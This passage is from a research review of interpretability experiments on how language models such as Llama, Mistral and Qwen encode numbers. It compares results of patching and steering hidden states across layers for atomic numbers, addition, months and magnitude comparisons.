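| Widening spiral | r cos θ, r sin θ, r | 72% | 0.82 |
| Even spiral | cos θ, sin θ, r | 70% | 0.76 |
| Circle and period | cos θ, sin θ, p | 60% | 0.51 |
| Grid | r, g, p | 48% | 0.81 |
| Line | r | 38% | 0.89 |
| Even spiral with shuffled angles | cos θ, sin θ, r | 20% | 0.64 |
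| Line with shuffled numbers | r | 10% | 0.01 |

Random guesses from 1 to 50 would come within 2 about 10% of the time, so the shuffled line did no better than chance. Shuffling the angles cut the even spiral's score from 70% to 20%, well below the plain line's. The model therefore does worse with a wrong column than with none, which is good evidence that it uses column information.

The line has the highest R², but far fewer of its answers come within 2. Its R² corresponds to a typical error of about 5. If such errors were normally distributed, 39% of the answers would come within 2, which almost exactly matches the observed share. The line therefore seems to give the model little more than a rough magnitude.

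The widening spiral's errors were more uneven. It placed 36 of the 50 elements to within 2, but judging by its R², it was typically off by about 11 on the other 14. Errors of that size would make sense if the model confused some elements with the ones above or below them in the table, which are usually 8 or 18 places away.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model uses the atomic number as a quantity. The arrangement with only a circle and the period contains no atomic number, but 60% of the answers it produced were still within 2 of the correct value. Period and group together identify each of the first 50 elements, so the model could recognise the element and then recall its number. For magnesium, for example, the later layers would then be retrieving the stored number 12 rather than rounding 12.4 to 12.

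Lei and Cooper also tried the widening spiral with a prompt about ordinary numbers, "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for number". They describe the result as poor and conclude that the spiral reflects knowledge of chemistry. The R² was negative (−0.49), but 48% of the answers came within 2, a higher share than for the line with the chemistry prompt. The shuffled angles are better evidence for their conclusion.

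### Why the swap fails after layer 30

Layer 20 is a quarter of the way through this 80-layer model, well before layer 40, where the classification probe confused neighbouring groups. Lei and Cooper used the widening spiral to repeat the swap at other layers. The average error fell until about layer 20, stayed fairly level until layer 30, then rose sharply.

The error rose because the model began to write something other than a number, which Lei and Cooper counted as an error of 50. The rise doesn't mean that the model's numbers became less accurate. They offer two reasons for the change. The first is that the model might write another token, such as "is", before the number. When it then writes the number, it also draws on other positions and on what earlier layers computed at "element", which a late swap doesn't change. The second is that the later layers may have shifted from geometric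 relationships to more abstract or context-dependent processing.

The first reason is enough to explain the failure, and experiments on arithmetic support it.

### Changing the numbers in an addition

Zhu and colleagues had Mistral-7B add four-digit numbers. They took one token's hidden state from a run in which the first number was 9999, inserted it into the original run, and measured how much the answer changed.

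Before layer 14, changing the number's tokens had a large effect, and changing the last token of the prompt had hardly any. After layer 20, the pattern reversed. Changing the other words in the prompt had almost no effect at any layer, although a probe could also decode the first number at the words that followed it.

Even at the number's own tokens, the model did not use everything a probe could read. Mistral has one token per digit, and a probe at a number's last digit can recover roughly the whole number. In one example, Zhu and colleagues gave the model 5678 + 1234 and, at layer 8, replaced the state at the 8 with the state at the last 9 of 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 6913, as if the first number had been 5679. Replacing the state at the 5 gave 10912, as if the first number had been 9678. The model seems to have used one digit from each token and not used the whole-number value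 at the last one. In some early layers the last digit had a larger effect than this account predicts, which remains unexplained.

They also tested the direction their probe had found for the size of the answer. They pushed the hidden state along it in six successive layers, at every token the model generated. Pushing in layers 14 to 19 worked best, making the answer larger 73% of the time. For 2936 + 3519, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. Pushing in layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and pushing in layers 25 to 30 left the answer at 6455. Pushing in the opposite direction made answers smaller, with a similar pattern across layers.

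The direction thus affects the size of the answer but gives little control over the exact number. When Zhu and colleagues calculated the push that should move the probe's reading to a particular value, the model kept giving its original answer. In the example, the last digit stayed at 5 while the size almost doubled. This would fit a model that represents the rough size and the last digit separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, but in a single example there is a one in ten chance that the last digit stays the same by accident.

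### Months in the prompt and months in the answer

Haim and McNamee found a similar division between layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is", where the correct answer is July. The task has 144 combinations of month and interval, and the models answered 95%, 85% and 70% of them correctly.

To change the input, the researchers added the difference between the average states for two months, such as March and May, at the token "March". The model should then answer September instead of July. To change the answer directly, they added the difference between the average states when the model predicted July and when it predicted September, this time at the last token. In both cases they measured how far the logits shifted from the old answer to the new one.

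Changing the input month or the interval mattered most in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the predicted month mattered most in the last third.

They then changed the direction and length of a state separately. At the last token, changing only the direction in the late layers was enough to shift the answer, while changing only the length had no effect in any layer. We should expect this of models that rescale the final state before computing the logits. At the input tokens, neither change alone shifted the answer. However, the direction-only edit replaced the state's whole direction with an average one instead of adding a difference, so it may have erased other information that the model needed.

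### Little effect where the geometry is clearest

Cacioli reports that models use magnitude mainly in early layers, although logarithmic spacing is clearest in late ones. In the Weber's law study, models answered questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Cacioli found a direction that tracked the logarithm of numbers, shifted hidden states along it, and compared the effect with shifts in ten random directions. An earlier version with written digits failed because the models were nearly always right, which left little room for change.

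| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.1 times |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.3 times |

The paper gives the effect of the magnitude direction at Llama's layer 23 as 0.001 in its table but 0.011 in its text, where the effect of random directions is 0.009. The discrepancy matters because 0.011 is also the effect at Mistral's layer 13, which Cacioli counts as evidence that the model uses the direction. With either value, though, the magnitude direction at layer 23 had little more effect than a random one.

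The largest effect was only 2.8 percentage points. The choice of direction was also somewhat arbitrary, because Cacioli fitted it to only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions fit perfectly. A separate check confirmed that it roughly matched the main direction of variation, but the model could be using a different one.

In the second experiment, from *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli shifted hidden states in Llama 3 8B Instruct along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. The task was again to pick the larger of two numbers. Cacioli measured the model's confidence as the gap between the logits of the two options. This gap averaged about 8.

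| Layer | Change in confidence | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 70 times |
| 8 | 0.242 | 44 times |
| 16 | 0.018 | 11 times |
| 23 | 0.058 | 34 times |
| 27 | 0.010 | 12 times |

The shift made the model more confident at layer 5 and less confident at layer 8, so the same distinction may serve different purposes at the two layers. Cacioli tested only one model in this experiment.

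Cacioli concludes from both studies that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that do the comparing. But the fall in the second table may come partly from the size of the shifts, which Cacioli set equal to the length of the probe's weight vector. Hidden states tend to be larger in later layers, so the probe's weights there can be smaller. Those layers therefore probably received smaller shifts when they needed larger ones. The effect of random shifts of the same size also fell, from 0.009 at layer 5 to 0.001 at layer 27. At layer 23, shifts along the probe's direction still had 34 times the effect of random ones, so the model may use that direction there too.

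### One neuron before the answer

Late layers can strongly affect a number when researchers intervene at the token just before it. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3 models to choose a number from a range and found a neuron in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B that influenced the choice. When they switched it off, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77% across 16 wordings of a request for a number between 1 and 40. None of 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003.

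In another prompt, Huang and Liu increased the neuron's activity just before the answer, and the model wrote 15 instead of 17. Qwen3 writes one digit at a time, so both answers begin with the token "1". The second digit changed even when they removed the edit before the model processed that "1". They traced part of the effect to attention, which lets the model use information stored at earlier positions.

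The edit also affected the token after the next one, so the late layers do more than prepare the next token. This evidence is limited because the model was choosing freely, not recalling or calculating a value, and Huang and Liu selected the example after seeing its result. They also searched for neurons only in the last quarter of the layers, so they can't tell whether neurons in earlier layers matter as much.

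### How position reconciles the results

| Study | State the researchers changed | Strong effect | Weak effect or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and Cooper | "element" in the prompt | Layers 20–30 of 80 | After layer 30 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Number in the prompt | Before layer 14 of 32 | After layer 20 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | After layer 20 of 32 | Before layer 14 |
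| Haim and McNamee | Month or interval in the prompt | First two thirds | Last third |
| Haim and McNamee | Last token of the prompt | Last third | First two thirds |
| Huang and Liu | Last token before the answer | Layer 29 of 36 | Not tested in early layers |

A number's representation in the prompt affects the output until attention has copied the information the model needs from it to the last token. Changing the original representation after that has no effect, because the output then depends on the last token's representation through to the final layer.

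Cacioli's results fit this account if the shifts worked mainly through the numbers in the question. By layer 23, the last token would already have most of the information it needed, even if the geometry at the numbers was still clear. But the method sections do not specify which tokens the shifts affected, so this is a guess.

The layer at which the effect moves from one position to the other varies. It was before layer 20 of 32 for addition in Mistral-7B and about two thirds of the way through for the months task. In Llama 3.1 70B it may have been as early as layer 30 of 80, although the result of that experiment also depended on whether the model went on to write a number.

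### What a model can read and what it can say

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found a gap between a linear probe's comparisons of two numbers and the model's own answers in all seven open models it tested, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. A typical question was whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, and each model saw one worked example first. The table shows the probe's results and the models' answers for four of the models and for the average of all seven.

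| Model | Probe | Stated answer | Stated answer after fine-tuning | With the probe's loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average of seven | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Much of the gap comes from how the models answered. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was also the correct choice in the worked example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. All the models improved with up to five examples, though the small ones stayed near chance when the two numbers were very close. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

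The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on 8,000 problems, while the models were given one. Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 problems shrank the average gap from 39 percentage points to about 5. A high probe score can therefore mean that a model has the information available but has not yet learned to use it for this question.

For the results in the last column, the researchers also trained each model so that a probe could more easily read the comparison at 90% of the model's depth. Average accuracy rose by another 3.2 points, though Llama 3.1's accuracy fell slightly. This is some evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. But the extra training can also change all the earlier layers, so the result doesn't show which representation helped. The researchers also did not edit hidden states while the models were answering.

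This study also complicates the output explanation. Llama 2's answers did not depend on which number was larger, yet a probe could recover the comparison almost perfectly, and across the models such probes did best in the higher layers. If late layers made only the coming output easy to recover, the comparison should have been hard to find there. This evidence is inconclusive because the probes used prompts without the worked example, and the models may have processed the question differently without it.

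### When a straight push leaves the curve

If pushing a hidden state along one direction doesn't change the output as intended, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the number. When the hidden states for different numbers lie on a curve, a straight push can move a state to a point where the hidden states for numbers don't normally lie. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is one reason they could not set an exact value.

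*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares two ways of changing a model's hidden states to shift its predictions from numbers around 300 towards numbers around 700. When the hidden states were pushed in a straight line, the predictions were much more spread out than normal by the time they averaged 500. Moving the hidden states along the curve instead brought the predictions to 500 with their normal spread, which shows that the straight path caused the extra spread.

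*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found the same advantage for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Following the curve changed the output more naturally than pushing in a straight line, by an average factor of 2.8 on the researchers' measure. But the right curve may be hard to identify, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions the usual view that weekdays form a ring.

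A successful push shows that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. Other layers may also compensate for a push in one layer, which could be why Zhu and colleagues had to push in several layers at once.

### Consequences for the three explanations

Late states at the last token determine the answer, as the output explanation predicts, but every other explanation predicts this too, because the unembedding reads the final state there. Zhu and colleagues found more useful evidence in Mistral's late layers, where replacing the last token's whole state changed the answer but pushing it along the direction for size did not. By then the model seems to hold the answer in a different form, perhaps one closer to the output token. However, the push had a fixed length, so it may have been too weak for the larger states in those layers.

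Huang and Liu's result shows that late layers before the last one can evidently store information that affects a token later than the next one. This also makes it less of a problem for the output explanation if a space came before the group number in Lei and Cooper's experiment.

The pushes in layers 14 to 19 give the calculation explanation some support. They changed the size of the answer, so later layers must take at least some information about size from the middle of the network. The explanation also requires later layers to turn that size into an exact number, but Llama's later layers produced many wrong numbers from artificial states.

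Cases in which the model didn't use what a probe could read support the measurement explanation. In the addition 5678 + 1234, a probe would have found an approximate whole number at the last digit, while the model used an exact digit from the same state. Similarly, a classification probe at layer 40 of Llama could be reading a rough group number that the model doesn't use and missing an exact one that it does.

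Researchers could test this with zinc and gallium, which have consecutive atomic numbers and belong to groups 12 and 13. In a prompt asking for zinc's group, they would shift the last token's hidden state at layer 40 across the probe's boundary between the two groups. If Llama then wrote 13, its later layers would depend on the same distinction that is blurred in the probe's results. If it still wrote 12, even after larger shifts along the curve of hidden states, it would probably get the exact group from somewhere else.
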